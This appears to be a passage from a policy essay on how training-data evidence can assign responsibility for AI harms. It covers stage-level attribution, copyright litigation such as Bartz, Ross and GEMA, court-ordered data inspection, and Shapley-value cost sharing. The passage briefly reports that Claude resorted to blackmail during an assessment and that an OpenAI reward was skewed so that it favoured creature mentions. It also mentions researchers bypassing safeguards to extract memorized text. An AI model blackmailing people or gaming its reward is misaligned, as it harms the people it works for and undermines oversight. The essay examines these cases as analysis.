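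Zhang and colleagues checked their estimates by retraining models with a stage left out. For small models that recognized handwritten digits, the average correlation between estimated and actual effects was about 0.95. For a language model fine-tuned to detect toxic comments, it was between 0.86 and 0.98, depending on the stage. The correlation was as low as 0.55 for one stage of a model that classified photographs of faces.

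They also used the method to investigate an unwanted behavior in the toxicity detector, which had learned to associate toxicity with words about race, gender and religion. They divided its training into ten stages. When they retrained it without the three that seemed to contribute most to this association, the association weakened.

The upper limit on the method's error grows exponentially with the number of training steps from the start of a stage to the end of training, so early stages are harder to assess, and pretraining is the hardest. The method also worked less well when poisoned examples were spread evenly through the training data, because every part of training then looked much the same. The calculations require a lot of computation for large models, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the method will work on them. It also requires a record of the parameters and the optimizer's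 state throughout training.

Even a perfect estimate could mislead an investigator in Claude's case. If Anthropic is right that post-training neither encouraged nor discouraged the blackmail, the effect of post-training would be close to zero, and pretraining would appear responsible. But Kutasov and colleagues mainly blame safety training that Anthropic did not do, and the estimate would miss that cause because there are no updates to remove.

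An omission caused a harm if the missing precaution would have prevented it. Anthropic's remedies are much better evidence about this than about where the blackmail came from. They show that better safety training would probably have prevented most of it. Whether Anthropic was at fault for leaving out that training depends on what the company knew. Kutasov and colleagues write that chat-based training had previously been enough for models that people mostly used for chatting, and that an assessment during Claude 4's training revealed the problem. An investigator would want to know what Anthropic did between that assessment and the release.

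### What outsiders could have learned

A public summary would have revealed little in either case. The EU's template has no field for reward signals, so OpenAI could have completed it without mentioning the Nerdy reward. The summary might have named OpenAI's own models as a source of synthetic data, but nobody could have inferred from this that mentions of goblins were spreading between models. OpenAI did not know that the reward favored mentions of creatures until it investigated, so even an honest summary published with GPT-5.1 would have left this out.

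For Claude, a summary would have listed web crawls, which obviously contain stories about evil AI, and described the post-training examples in general terms. The template doesn't require developers to report what the data lack, so the summary could have omitted the important fact that these examples included almost no tool use. The AI Office could ask for more in the confidential technical documentation.

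Only the developers held the evidence, so outsiders have to rely on their accounts. Outsiders can't recalculate OpenAI's figure of 76.2% or check whether training for coding or other skills encouraged the blackmail by Anthropic's model. The companies also decided which behaviors to investigate and what to publish. A developer facing a lawsuit over an injury would have much less reason to be open than one explaining why its model mentioned goblins.

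The accounts still have some value. OpenAI blamed its own reward, and Kutasov and colleagues blamed their own company's safety training, so neither had an obvious reason to invent these findings. The claim about portrayals of evil AI on the internet deserves more suspicion, because it is the most convenient part of Anthropic's explanation and has the least direct evidence.

Independent researchers can test whether such explanations are plausible, as Zhao et al. and Tice et al. did with their own models. They would need the developer's records to establish what happened inside a particular commercial model. OpenAI could compare goblin responses with others only because it still had the responses and their scores. Requiring developers to keep such records for several years might therefore help investigators more than requiring a longer public summary.

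## What training data have proved in copyright cases

Training data have served as evidence far more often in copyright cases than in cases about harmful behavior, because copyright law treats unauthorized copying as a wrong in itself. A novelist whose book is in the data can sue over the copy without showing that it affected the model's output. American courts can also award statutory damages, an amount per work that requires no proof of financial loss. The developer can reply that it had a right to copy, and in the United States it usually invokes fair use, a doctrine that lets courts excuse some copying after weighing its purpose, its effect on the market for the original and other factors.

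A developer acquires a work and then trains a model on it. The model may then store the work or reproduce it for users. Copyright owners have sued over each of these acts, and each claim requires different proof.

| Case | Disputed act | Main evidence about the data | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartz v. Anthropic (San Francisco) | Downloading pirated books | Records of the pirated libraries | $1.5 billion settlement |
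| Kadrey v. Meta (San Francisco) | Downloading books and training on them | Meta's internal records | Meta won on training |
| Kneschke v. LAION (Hamburg) | Downloading a photograph to build a dataset | The public dataset | LAION won, also on appeal |
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross (Philadelphia) | Training on legal summaries | The training documents | Thomson Reuters won on appeal; Ross has asked for a rehearing |
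| GEMA v. OpenAI (Munich) | Storing and reproducing song lyrics | ChatGPT's answers | GEMA mostly won; OpenAI appealed |
| Getty Images v. Stability AI (London) | Distributing a model said to contain copies | Evidence of how the model works | Stability AI mostly won; Getty got permission to appeal |

### Pirated libraries and the Works List

Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was fair use, and so was scanning printed books that Anthropic had bought. He did not excuse Anthropic for downloading more than 7 million pirated copies to build a permanent library. Anthropic agreed to settle that August, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved the settlement on 20 July 2026.

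To pay the owners, the parties had to establish which books Anthropic had downloaded. The *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the resulting Works List. To qualify, a book had to be in Anthropic's versions of two pirate collections, LibGen and PiLiMi, and have an ISBN or an ASIN, the numbers that publishers and Amazon use to identify books. Its owner also had to have registered the copyright within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded the book or within three months of publication. The collections came with catalog data, so the lawyers could match a file to its ISBN and then to a copyright registration. They counted each registration number once, which produced a list of 482,460 works, about 7% of the number of copies downloaded.

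Dividing $1.5 billion equally among these works gives $3,109 each. The court estimated the payment at about $3,000 before costs and fees, four times the usual statutory minimum of $750. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) reports that the lawyers, who first asked for $300 million, will receive about $101.5 million of the fund. Authors and publishers split each work's payment according to their contracts or, except for educational works, a default formula. By April 2026, owners had claimed 91.3% of the works. According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, the first payments, which cover about 70% of each award, were expected in the week of 23 November 2026.

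This is the largest allocation anyone has based on records of an AI developer's data, and it was possible because nobody had to measure how much each book influenced a model. A bestseller and a forgotten manual receive the same amount. The settlement also depended on an existing public register. Even so, some owners disputed the count. Currier (2026), in *Authors, publishers near final approval of $1.5 billion Anthropic copyright settlement*, quotes a report of one author's objection that the list treats a registration as one work, although a single registration can cover several books. The judge rejected requests to expand the list, partly because owners of books not on it can still sue.

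The records did not establish that Claude had learned from the pirated books. In the settlement agreement, Anthropic states that no part of either collection was in the training data of any model it released commercially. The statement does not cover unreleased models. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2026) nevertheless describes the payment as compensation for using the books to train Claude. The authors gave up their claims over past copying, including copying for training, but kept any claims over what Claude writes.

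Thirteen authors who sued Meta had similar evidence but gained much less from it. Meta's internal records showed that it had downloaded books from LibGen and other pirate libraries for its Llama models. Judge Vince Chhabria nevertheless ruled for Meta on training, also in June 2025. He considered the downloads together with their purpose, whereas Alsup had treated the pirated library as a separate use. He thought such training would often be illegal because a model can flood the market with competing books, but these authors had offered no meaningful evidence that Llama had done so. His ruling covered only the thirteen authors and left open their claim that Meta had shared pirated books with others while downloading them.

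The photographer Robert Kneschke could show without a court's help that LAION had used his picture, because he could find it in the public dataset LAION-5B. He sued over the copy that LAION had downloaded to compare the picture with its caption. The dataset was evidence of the copying, but the outcome depended on LAION's purpose. The Hamburg Regional Court ruled in September 2024 that an exception for scientific research allowed the copy, and a higher court upheld the result in December 2025.

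### Training documents in the Ross case

Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions. According to *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), Ross obtained its training data by hiring a company called LegalEase, which wrote about 25,000 memos with the help of a subcontractor, Morae Global. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, labeled "great", "good", "topical" or "irrelevant". The drafters wrote the questions using thousands of headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law that Thomson Reuters' editors write for its Westlaw database.

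A memo could resemble a headnote without copying it, because headnotes often follow the wording of the court's opinion. Judge Stephanos Bibas, who heard the case in the lower court, therefore compared all three texts. He started with 2,830 headnotes that Ross's own expert had identified as close to the memos and unlike the opinions. He decided that no reasonable juror could doubt that 2,243 of them had been copied. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, a law firm, reports that he did not use an expert on similarity because, as a judge, he was an ordinary user of headnotes.

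Ruling out a common source is a stricter test than finding a matching phrase, and it was practical because the dataset was small and every memo was readable. It showed how the headnotes had entered the training data, but not that any particular headnote had changed the search engine's results. Thomson Reuters didn't have to prove that.

The courts also did not have to divide responsibility among Ross, LegalEase and Morae Global. On appeal, Ross did not contest that it was responsible for what the other two had done. Bibas had also rejected Ross's defense of innocent infringement. A developer sued over an injury might have more reason to argue that its contractor chose the harmful material, because the injured person often has to prove that somebody was careless.

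In February 2025, Bibas revised his 2023 ruling in the US District Court for the District of Delaware and rejected fair use without sending the question to a jury. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, agreed on 29 September 2026. Judge Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court found that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross had used them for much the same purpose as Thomson Reuters, to compete with it.

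The Third Circuit's ruling for Thomson Reuters against Ross was the first by a US appeals court on fair use in AI training, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). It is of limited use against chatbot developers because Ross's system retrieved existing passages rather than writing new text. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed this difference, though lawyers expect the parties in other AI cases to test how far its reasoning extends. In November, Ross asked all of the Third Circuit's judges to reconsider the decision, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question," as quoted in Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

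### Whether a model contains a copy

In November 2025, courts in Munich and London ruled within a week of each other on whether a finished model can be a copy of its training data, and they reached opposite conclusions.

In the Munich case, GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine German songs in response to simple requests. The court compared ChatGPT's answers with the lyrics in the training data and found the lyrics too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the court was convinced that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics in reproducible form. OpenAI objected that the models store only numbers spread over many parameters. The court considered this irrelevant as long as the model could produce recognizable lyrics, according to the law firm CMS.

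OpenAI also relied on the EU's exception for text and data mining, which permits copying works to analyze them automatically. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court applied this exception to preparing the training data but not to the training itself. The court reasoned that a lasting copy in the model no longer serves any analysis.

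The ruling is one of the few to address who is responsible for an output. OpenAI argued that users produce the lyrics by asking for them. The court held OpenAI responsible because it had selected the training data and designed and operated the models, and because the users' requests were so simple. The court dismissed a separate claim that ChatGPT had violated personal rights by attributing altered lyrics to the songwriters. That claim was closer to an ordinary complaint about harmful behavior because it concerned an error in ChatGPT's output.

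In *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, Wyczik criticizes the Munich judgment for treating an accidental effect of training as copying. He thinks this stretches the meaning of "reproduction" and defeats the purpose of the mining exception. OpenAI announced an appeal. The law firm Härting was surprised that the judges had not referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice.

In July 2026, GEMA won a second case in the same court, against the music generator Suno, over six songs including "Daddy Cool" and "Mambo No. 5". The German music site laut.de reports in *KI-Urteil* (2026) that Suno denied copying the works directly but admitted using "Forever Young", among others, during development. The court ordered Suno to disclose its related profits. That judgment was not final either, and the OpenAI appeal was still pending.

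In London, Getty Images sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion. Stability AI admitted that it had trained the model on at least some of Getty's photographs. But Getty had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom, and it dropped its claim about training during the trial. It also dropped its claim about copied outputs after Stability AI blocked the prompts that had produced them. The remaining copyright question was whether Stability AI had brought an "infringing copy" into the country by making the model available there. Justice Joanna Smith ruled that it hadn't, because Stable Diffusion's parameters do not store the photographs and never have. In December 2025 she allowed Getty to appeal that ruling.

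The two judgments rest on different evidence and different laws, so they conflict less than they seem to. GEMA had answers from the model that matched the lyrics, while Getty's remaining claim did not depend on any output, and Getty's own expert accepted that the model stored no images. A British judge could still find that a language model that recites songs contains a copy of them.

Getty won a small part of its trademark claim because early versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes added Getty's watermark to the images they generated. The watermark is good evidence that Getty's photographs, as a group, affected the model. But the model could have learned it from any of a huge number of pictures, so the watermark cannot be traced to one photograph. This may be the most instructive evidence in the case for a dispute about harmful behavior, since it connects an output to a supplier even though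 the cause is spread across many photographs.

### What a memorized passage can prove

People outside the company can use memorization to investigate training data without access to them. A model that reproduces a long passage was almost certainly trained on it. Suppose a model reproduces a particular 50-token passage half the time. The probability of the passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so each token must have a probability of about 98.6% on average (0.986^50 ≈ 0.5). If each correct token had a probability of only 50%, the model would produce the whole passage about once in a quadrillion attempts. In the Munich case, the corresponding probabilities were often close to 100%, according to Mondaq, a legal news service.

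Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues used this measure in 2025 to test open models on published books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce passages covering 42% of the first Harry Potter book at least half the time. The figure was 0.13% for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the first named plaintiff against Meta. In January 2026, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues reported similar tests on commercial chatbots. They recovered 95.8% of the Harry Potter book nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8% and Grok 3 produced 70.3% without a bypass, while GPT-4.1 stopped after about 4%.

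A model that recites a book probably trained on its text, but as the difference between the two novels suggests, it may also have trained on books it can't recite. Meta had used the thirteen authors' books to train Llama, yet the tests in their lawsuit got no more than about 50 words of any one book out of it.

A recited passage also does not show where the developer got the text. Fans quote Harry Potter on thousands of websites, so a model could learn a famous page without a pirated copy of the novel. Proving the claims against Anthropic therefore required records of the downloads, which questioning Claude could not have replaced. Precautions that protect authors, such as filters that stop a chatbot from reciting books, also make it harder for outsiders to detect what the model has memorized.

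### Inspecting OpenAI's data

For most works, copyright owners need to see the actual training data. In American lawsuits they can get access through discovery, when each side must give the other relevant evidence. Authors and news publishers suing OpenAI and Microsoft have obtained more access this way than any disclosure law would have given them. Their inspections of the data began before a judicial panel combined their cases in one New York court in 2025.

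Under a September 2024 agreement in the authors' cases, their lawyers and experts could examine training data at OpenAI's San Francisco office. After showing identification and signing a confidentiality agreement, they worked in a secure room on a computer without internet access. They had to leave phones and recording devices outside. They could take notes but not copy the training data into them.

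The New York Times and the Daily News searched OpenAI's training data on two virtual machines that OpenAI had set up for them. In November 2024 their lawyers told the court that they had spent more than 150 hours searching and that OpenAI's engineers had then erased the programs and results on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the material but not the folder structure and file names, so the publishers could no longer use it to tell where their articles had gone into the models. OpenAI blamed a change to the machine's settings that the publishers had requested. The arrangement of files can matter as much as their contents, because an article in a folder that the developer collected but never used did not influence the model.

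Inspection also can't cover data that were deleted before a lawsuit began. OpenAI deleted two collections of books in 2022, before the first of these lawsuits. Authors suing the company allege that the books came from LibGen and have been trying to find out why OpenAI deleted them.

The court has also ordered OpenAI to disclose outputs. In January 2026, Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order that the company hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI had proposed to search them itself and provide only those that involved the plaintiffs' works. The plaintiffs can use the full sample to estimate how often ChatGPT reproduces their work, which they could not do with only the matching conversations.

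Court-ordered access reveals much more than a public summary, but to fewer people. The plaintiffs' experts could search the actual text, and their lawyers could question OpenAI's employees under oath. They had to keep what they found confidential, so other injured people and researchers cannot use it. The plaintiffs also needed enough money for years of litigation, and they had to make a plausible case before they saw anything. Public disclosure could help people make that initial case. An accurate list of sources would give a writer with no lawyer some reason to sue or to drop the matter, which is also the appeal of the list of works in California's AB 412.

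### Presuming that a developer used a work

Some European legislators want to solve the problem of access by shifting the burden of proof to developers. In March 2026 the European Parliament adopted a resolution that calls for a rebuttable presumption of use. If a developer did not meet its transparency duties, a court would assume that it had trained on the copyright owner's work unless the developer proved otherwise. The resolution is not binding. Only the Commission can propose such a law, and it was still collecting opinions on AI and copyright that autumn.

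A bill that French senators introduced in December 2025 would instead presume that a developer used a copyrighted work whenever a clue from the system's development, deployment or output makes that plausible, even if the developer had published everything the law requires. A chatbot's close imitation of a songwriter's lyrics might be enough. The bill has to pass both the Senate and the National Assembly to become law.

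Developers mainly object that a presumption would require them to prove that a work was absent from their training data. The objection is weaker when a developer has kept its data, because it can search them far more easily than an author can. A presumption would also reward developers that keep good records, whereas at present a developer may be safer if it has none. The objection is much stronger for a small company that fine-tunes someone else's model, since it has never seen the original data and may have no right to inspect them. A search could also miss translations and altered copies, so even an honest developer might be unable to prove that a work was absent.

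Another difficulty with the Parliament's version is that the EU's public summary doesn't list individual works. A developer could complete the summary correctly and still leave novelists unsure whether their books were used. The presumption would then help only against developers that broke the rules, unless legislators also required more detail. The French version avoids this problem but relies on judges to decide which clues are sufficient. If they accepted a similar style, nearly every popular author could invoke the presumption against nearly every large model.

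Under either proposal, the developer could still argue that the law allowed the use. The mining exception, for example, covers works whose owners did not opt out.

### Why copying is easier to prove than harm

The thousand joke posts about the cleaning mixture show the limits of the comparison with copyright. If the author of one post sued over copying, a search of the training data could settle whether the developer had copied it. The user injured by the chatbot's advice would learn much less from the same search, because one post among a thousand may not have changed the advice.

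Meta made a similar argument in the case brought by the thirteen authors. Its expert calculated that a single book changed Llama's scores on standard tests by less than 0.06%, which Meta called no different from noise. Infringement does not depend on how much the model learned from a book, so the small effect did not make the copying lawful. In an injury case, showing that one post had a similarly small effect might defeat the claim against the person who wrote it.

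Courts do consider effects when they decide fair use, and the thirteen authors failed on this point. They could show that Meta had their books but not how Llama had affected their sales. An injured user who won full access to the training data but had no other evidence would be in much the same position.

Several of the methods still carry over. An expert could use the secure room in San Francisco to look for dangerous advice as easily as to look for novels. A list of works would be less useful, since no register of harmful posts exists and the parties would have to agree on what counts as harmful. But the three-way comparison in the Ross case suggests testing any claim that a fine-tuning example came from a particular source by checking whether both could have taken the shared material from somewhere else.

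Recited text would be strongest as evidence of cause when the wording itself does the harm. If a chatbot repeats an obscure blog's false accusation about someone word for word, finding the same text in the training data makes the blog a probable source, especially if the accusation appears nowhere else. Most harmful advice isn't worded distinctively enough to be traced this way.

Internal records may be the most useful material obtained in discovery, because they bear on whether the developer was at fault. Writers suing Meta obtained messages in which employees discussed using pirated books and worried about doing so. A similar message about dangerous household advice would show that the developer knew of the risk, even if no expert could trace the chatbot's answer to a single post. The Munich court's reasons for blaming OpenAI rather than its users would also apply to the cleaning-mixture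 case, because the developer chose the data and designed the model, and the user asked an ordinary question.

A presumption of use would help the injured user very little, because it would establish only that the posts were in the training data. The user would still have to prove that the posts contributed to the harm. To change that, legislators would have to let courts presume causation when a developer withholds evidence, which is a matter for product liability law.

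## Paying or charging data sources by their contribution

Data valuation tries to measure how much each source contributed to a model, whereas the *Bartz* settlement set the same amount for every book. Researchers treat a model's performance as the joint product of all its training data sources, then give each source a share. Most of them want to pay people for useful data, but the same calculation could divide the cost of a harm. This makes data valuation the most explicit proposal for allocation, which means deciding who pays how much.

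### The Shapley value

Most of these proposals use the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a joint result among the players in a game. If the sources are added to the training data one at a time, a source's share is how much the result changes when it is added, averaged over all possible orders.

Let n be the number of sources and v(S) the result when only the sources in group S are present. The share of source i is:

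φᵢ = (1/n) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / B(n − 1, |S|)

The sum runs over every group S that does not include i, and the difference in brackets is what i adds to that group. B(n − 1, |S|) is the number of groups of size |S| that the other sources can form. Dividing by it makes each group size count equally.

Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole result.
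- Symmetry: two sources that would add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- Null player: a source that never changes anything gets nothing.
- Linearity: if the result is the sum of two others, such as the harms to two users, each source's share is the sum of its shares in both.

Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility do not satisfy efficiency, which requires the shares to add up to the whole harm. For the thousand joke posts about the cleaning mixture, the degrees added up to about 2.5 instead of 1. The Shapley value gives each post one thousandth of the harm, whatever the threshold.

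Now suppose two forums, A and B, carry the same joke, and a fine-tuning dataset, C, teaches the chatbot to give instructions confidently. The chatbot causes $12,000 in harm if it is trained on C and at least one of the forums.

| Order in which the sources join | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 12 |
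| C, A, B | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 8 |

A but-for test would give C all 12 and the forums nothing, because each forum makes the other unnecessary. The Shapley value gives each forum 2, since each completes the harmful combination in one of the six orders in which the three sources can be added.

If a third forum also contains the joke, the harm is still $12,000, but C's share rises to $9,000 and each forum's falls to $1,000. C's share rises because C adds nothing only when it comes first, which happens in a quarter of the orderings with four sources, compared with a third with three. With a thousand such forums, C's share would be almost the full $12,000, and each forum would owe about one cent.

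The shares also depend on whether the harm is divided among forums or single posts. In the earlier example of three forums with 450, 300 and 250 posts and a threshold of 600, the largest forum needs one of the others in order to cause the harm, just as C does, so it gets 8 of the 12 and the others get 2 each. Dividing the 12 among single posts and adding up the shares by forum gives 5.4, 3.6 and 3.

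### Data Shapley

Two groups of researchers applied the Shapley value to training data in early 2019. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, hoped it could help divide profits among contributors and set compensation for data breaches. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, called their version Data Shapley. The players are training items or whole sources, and the result is the trained model's performance on test data. Ghorbani and Zou stress that the value of data depends on the learning algorithm, the performance measure and the rest of the data, so it is not universal.

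An exact calculation requires training a separate model for every possible group of sources. In one experiment, Ghorbani and Zou valued patient data from 22 British health centers, which can form about 4.2 million groups, so they used an approximation. They added the sources one by one in a random order, retrained the model each time and recorded the change in its performance. When adding more data hardly changed the performance, they counted the remaining sources as adding nothing, then started again with another order.

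For predicting colon cancer, the center in Nottingham got a clearly negative value, meaning its data tended to make the predictions worse. Ghorbani and Zou suspected that its patients were unusual. Age was the strongest predictor in the whole population, but in Nottingham the patients who developed the disease were not significantly older than those who did not.

### Values from a single training run

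Even this approximation needs far too many training runs for a large language model. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, avoid retraining by dividing up the improvement at each training step. In the simplest version, an item's value grows by the following amount whenever training uses it:

η ∇L(x) · ∇L(z)

Here η is the step size, L is the loss, z is the training item and x is a test text. The product is positive if learning from z also makes the model better at predicting x. A second version adds a term for interactions between items in the same step, so copies of a text split the value between them.

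Wang and colleagues tested the method on a small version of GPT-2. Compared with ordinary training, the method's simple form took hardly any longer, and the form with interactions took about twice as long. About 16% of the texts in a well-known, carefully selected dataset got negative values. When the researchers removed those texts and retrained the model, it reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps, so the values contained useful information.

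This speed requires extra assumptions. Each training step starts from parameters that all the earlier data produced, so the values do not show how a model would behave if it had never seen a particular source. The test text also has to exist before training begins. A developer that had not thought to test for dangerous household advice would have no values for it, unless it had saved checkpoints from which to estimate them later.

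The method also assumes a basic training algorithm, whereas most developers use one called Adam, which adjusts each step according to earlier ones. In *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used repeated retraining to calculate values for the same data and model design under both algorithms. The correlation was only 0.06. Some of this disagreement may be noise, because values for single items are unstable when training involves chance. Their version of the method for Adam runs at about 95% of normal training speed. Still, if the finding holds, the charge for a forum post could depend on which training algorithm the developer chose.

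### Royalties and data as labor

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, use the Shapley value to calculate royalties. Suppose that a customer pays for a picture, x. The contribution of a group of copyright owners, S, is:

v(S) = log [p_S(x) / p_∅(x)]

The numerator is the probability that a model trained with their works would generate the picture, and the denominator is the same probability for a model trained only on public domain material. After the developer keeps its share of the payment, each owner receives a fraction of the rest equal to their Shapley value divided by the sum of all owners' values. Owners with negative values receive nothing.

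Wang and colleagues fine-tuned an image model on different combinations of paintings by Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt. The artist whose style a generated picture resembled got the largest share of the payment. They also fine-tuned a model on the logos of four brands, then had it generate logos for two other brands, Coca-Cola and DHL. The four brands got nearly equal shares. The researchers consider this sensible because it favors nobody, but the formula distributes the whole payment even when no owner's work had much to do with the output. If it divided damages instead, four companies that had little to do with the output might each pay about a quarter.

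They expect the scheme to work best with a few data owners, because the shares of small sources would be tiny and unreliable. This would exclude most people whose writing is in a web crawl.

Several proposals would pay people for their data. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, one of the researchers behind *DataDignity*, argued in *Who Owns the Future?* (2013) that people should receive small payments when data about them prove useful. He and the economist Glen Weyl later called their program "data dignity". With Imanol Arrieta-Ibarra and others, they proposed in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018) that people who produce data should be able to bargain collectively for pay, as workers do. In 2019 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called for a "data dividend" that would give residents a share of the wealth made from their data. If everyone received the same dividend, there would be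 no need to measure each person's contribution.

In *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) doubt that a single attribution method can serve everyone. They distinguish creators, publishers, platforms, AI companies and users, whose interests conflict even within each group. A novelist may want to be well paid but also free to use a chatbot trained on other people's novels. They propose that the groups negotiate the purpose of attribution for each use, then test whether the chosen method achieves it. A blanket license may be enough for creators who only want money, but a writer who wants to build a reputation needs credit by name. Some people harmed by AI would have no place in these negotiations, such as someone whose face appears in a fake image but who is neither a creator nor a user.

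### Licenses that pay by attribution

Music companies have begun to introduce such payments, although music is a difficult case. *Computational Copyright* (2023) points out that a streaming service can identify which song it played, whereas a generative model makes something new from its training data.

In September 2025 the Swedish music rights society STIM licensed its members' songs to Songfox, a Stockholm start-up that generates music. STIM called this the world's first such agreement (Desmarais, 2025). According to CISAC's *STIM launches world’s first collective AI music licence*, songwriters earn royalties from training and from the use of the outputs. The license requires a neutral company to trace each output to the works that influenced it, and STIM's preferred provider is Sureel. STIM deliberately began with a limited number of songs.

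Sureel may not remain neutral. Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group acquires Sureel AI* reports that Warner, one of the largest music companies, agreed to buy it in June 2026. Warner says Sureel will continue to serve the whole industry as a standalone platform. But songwriters with other companies now have good reason to want an outsider to check Sureel's calculations.

Other schemes are less advanced or less precise. Sound On Sound's *LANDR expand Fair Trade AI programme* reports that LANDR, a music distributor, gives participating artists 25% of its net revenue from AI licenses, split according to their contribution to the dataset. That could just mean the number of songs they supply. Hypebot's *SOCAN and Musical AI to Track (and Eventually Pay) Creators* (2026) describes a Canadian project to record which compositions and recordings influenced an output, but the project has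 not yet created a royalty system. In November 2026 the AI company Sonilo promised to compensate artists in a deal with Symphonic, though Hypebot's *AI Companies Want Independent Music. This Time, They're Asking Permission* (2026) reports that questions about royalties and consent remain open.

These schemes all divide income, so a songwriter who joins one risks little if the measurement of contribution is wrong. Someone who had to pay damages based on that measurement would have much more reason to dispute it.

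### Turning a value into a charge

A negative value only means that the data made a model worse at a particular test, so it doesn't measure blame. The patients in Nottingham had done nothing wrong. In the royalty experiments, proceedings of the European Parliament got a negative value for generating medical abstracts, probably because many of them are in languages other than English.

It makes more sense to let v measure the harm itself, as in the example of the two forums and the fine-tuning dataset. This works because the Shapley value can divide costs as well as gains. A source's value is then positive if it increased the harm and negative if it reduced the harm.

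Suppose that two sources have values of 10 and 6, and a set of safety advice has a value of −4, for a total harm of 12. Under the efficiency axiom, the two sources would pay 10 and 6, with 12 going to the injured person and 4 to the supplier of the safety advice. Setting the negative value to zero, as in the royalty formula, and rescaling the others to total 12 would reduce their charges to 7.5 and 4.5. Neither method is obviously fairer.

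A source can also reduce harm even if its content is bad. When Paulo and colleagues removed the least influential fifth of the bad career advice from their training data, the model became more misaligned. A charging scheme might therefore reward whoever wrote that fifth, because their bad advice was less damaging than the rest.

The choice of players matters even more. If the calculation includes only data sources, the developer bears none of the cost. If the developer joins A, B and C as a fourth player, and no harm can occur without the developer, then the developer and C each get 5 and the forums get 1 each. Wang and colleagues suggest a similar approach for deciding how much of a royalty payment the developer should keep. But a developer makes many decisions, and each could be a separate player. In Blank and colleagues' sycophancy experiment, for example, dividing the result among the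 pairs of responses would leave out the decision about which model to imitate.

*Rethinking Data Value* (2025) proposes a version of the Shapley value in which contributors join in the order of the production process, with raw data first. This can increase the payment for raw data, which may get only half of the joint gain under the ordinary rule. For a harm, the same order can reduce the share assigned to raw data. If the forums always come before C, the fine-tuning dataset, then C completes the harmful combination every time and its supplier owes all 12. That may be right if C's supplier could see what was already in the model, but the supplier may not have known.

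### The choice of measure

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer 1% of the time after training on neither of two sources, 2% with only the first, 10% with only the second and 50% with both. The first source's share of the increase is 42% if we measure the increase in the probability of the answer, and 29% if we use the logarithm of the probability, as in the royalty proposal. Both measures rank the four versions of the chatbot in the same order, and neither is clearly wrong.

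Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, found that choices made in calculating contributions can change payments a great deal. For example, the Shapley value requires a result for every group of data, including groups too small for anyone to normally train a model on. An analyst can train a model on these groups anyway or treat them as useless. In a credit dataset, changing the size below which groups counted as useless could alter the typical person's payment by about five times the average payment, and some people's by up to 15 times.

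As with attribution methods, an analyst could pick whichever measure favors one side, and Diehl and Wilson show that finding it often takes little extra computation. Even an honest analyst may have no principled reason to prefer one measure over another. Diehl and Wilson argue that the axioms make the shares fair only if the people affected agree on what to measure.

The but-for approach, which removes one source from the full dataset, avoids some of these problems because it ignores small groups and its ranking stays the same when the scale changes. But it still assigns no contribution to duplicates.

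The test data can also affect the contribution values. Shen, Yang and Liu (2026), in *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, found that small random changes to test data moved the values toward zero and made fewer of them positive. They could largely correct for this, but they used a simple model that classifies items by their nearest neighbors, so the size of the problem for chatbots is uncertain.

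### Copies, consent and fault

Wang and colleagues warn that a copyright owner could inflate their royalties by supplying extra copies of their work. For example, if two owners have identical sources and either source alone could produce the full gain of 12, each owner would get 6. If one owner added a second copy, the gain would be split equally among three copies, and that owner would get 8.

When sources are charged, copying can instead lower what a source owes. In the example with C, suppose that forum A carries ten copies of the joke and each copy counts as a separate source. A's total charge falls from 2 to about 0.9, forum B's falls to 0.09, and C's rises to 11. A would pay less even though it spread the dangerous joke more widely. Counting all the copies on one forum as a single source would prevent this, but one owner could then set up ten forums. And if A and B merged, they would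 pay 6 together instead of 4, although the model learned from the same text.

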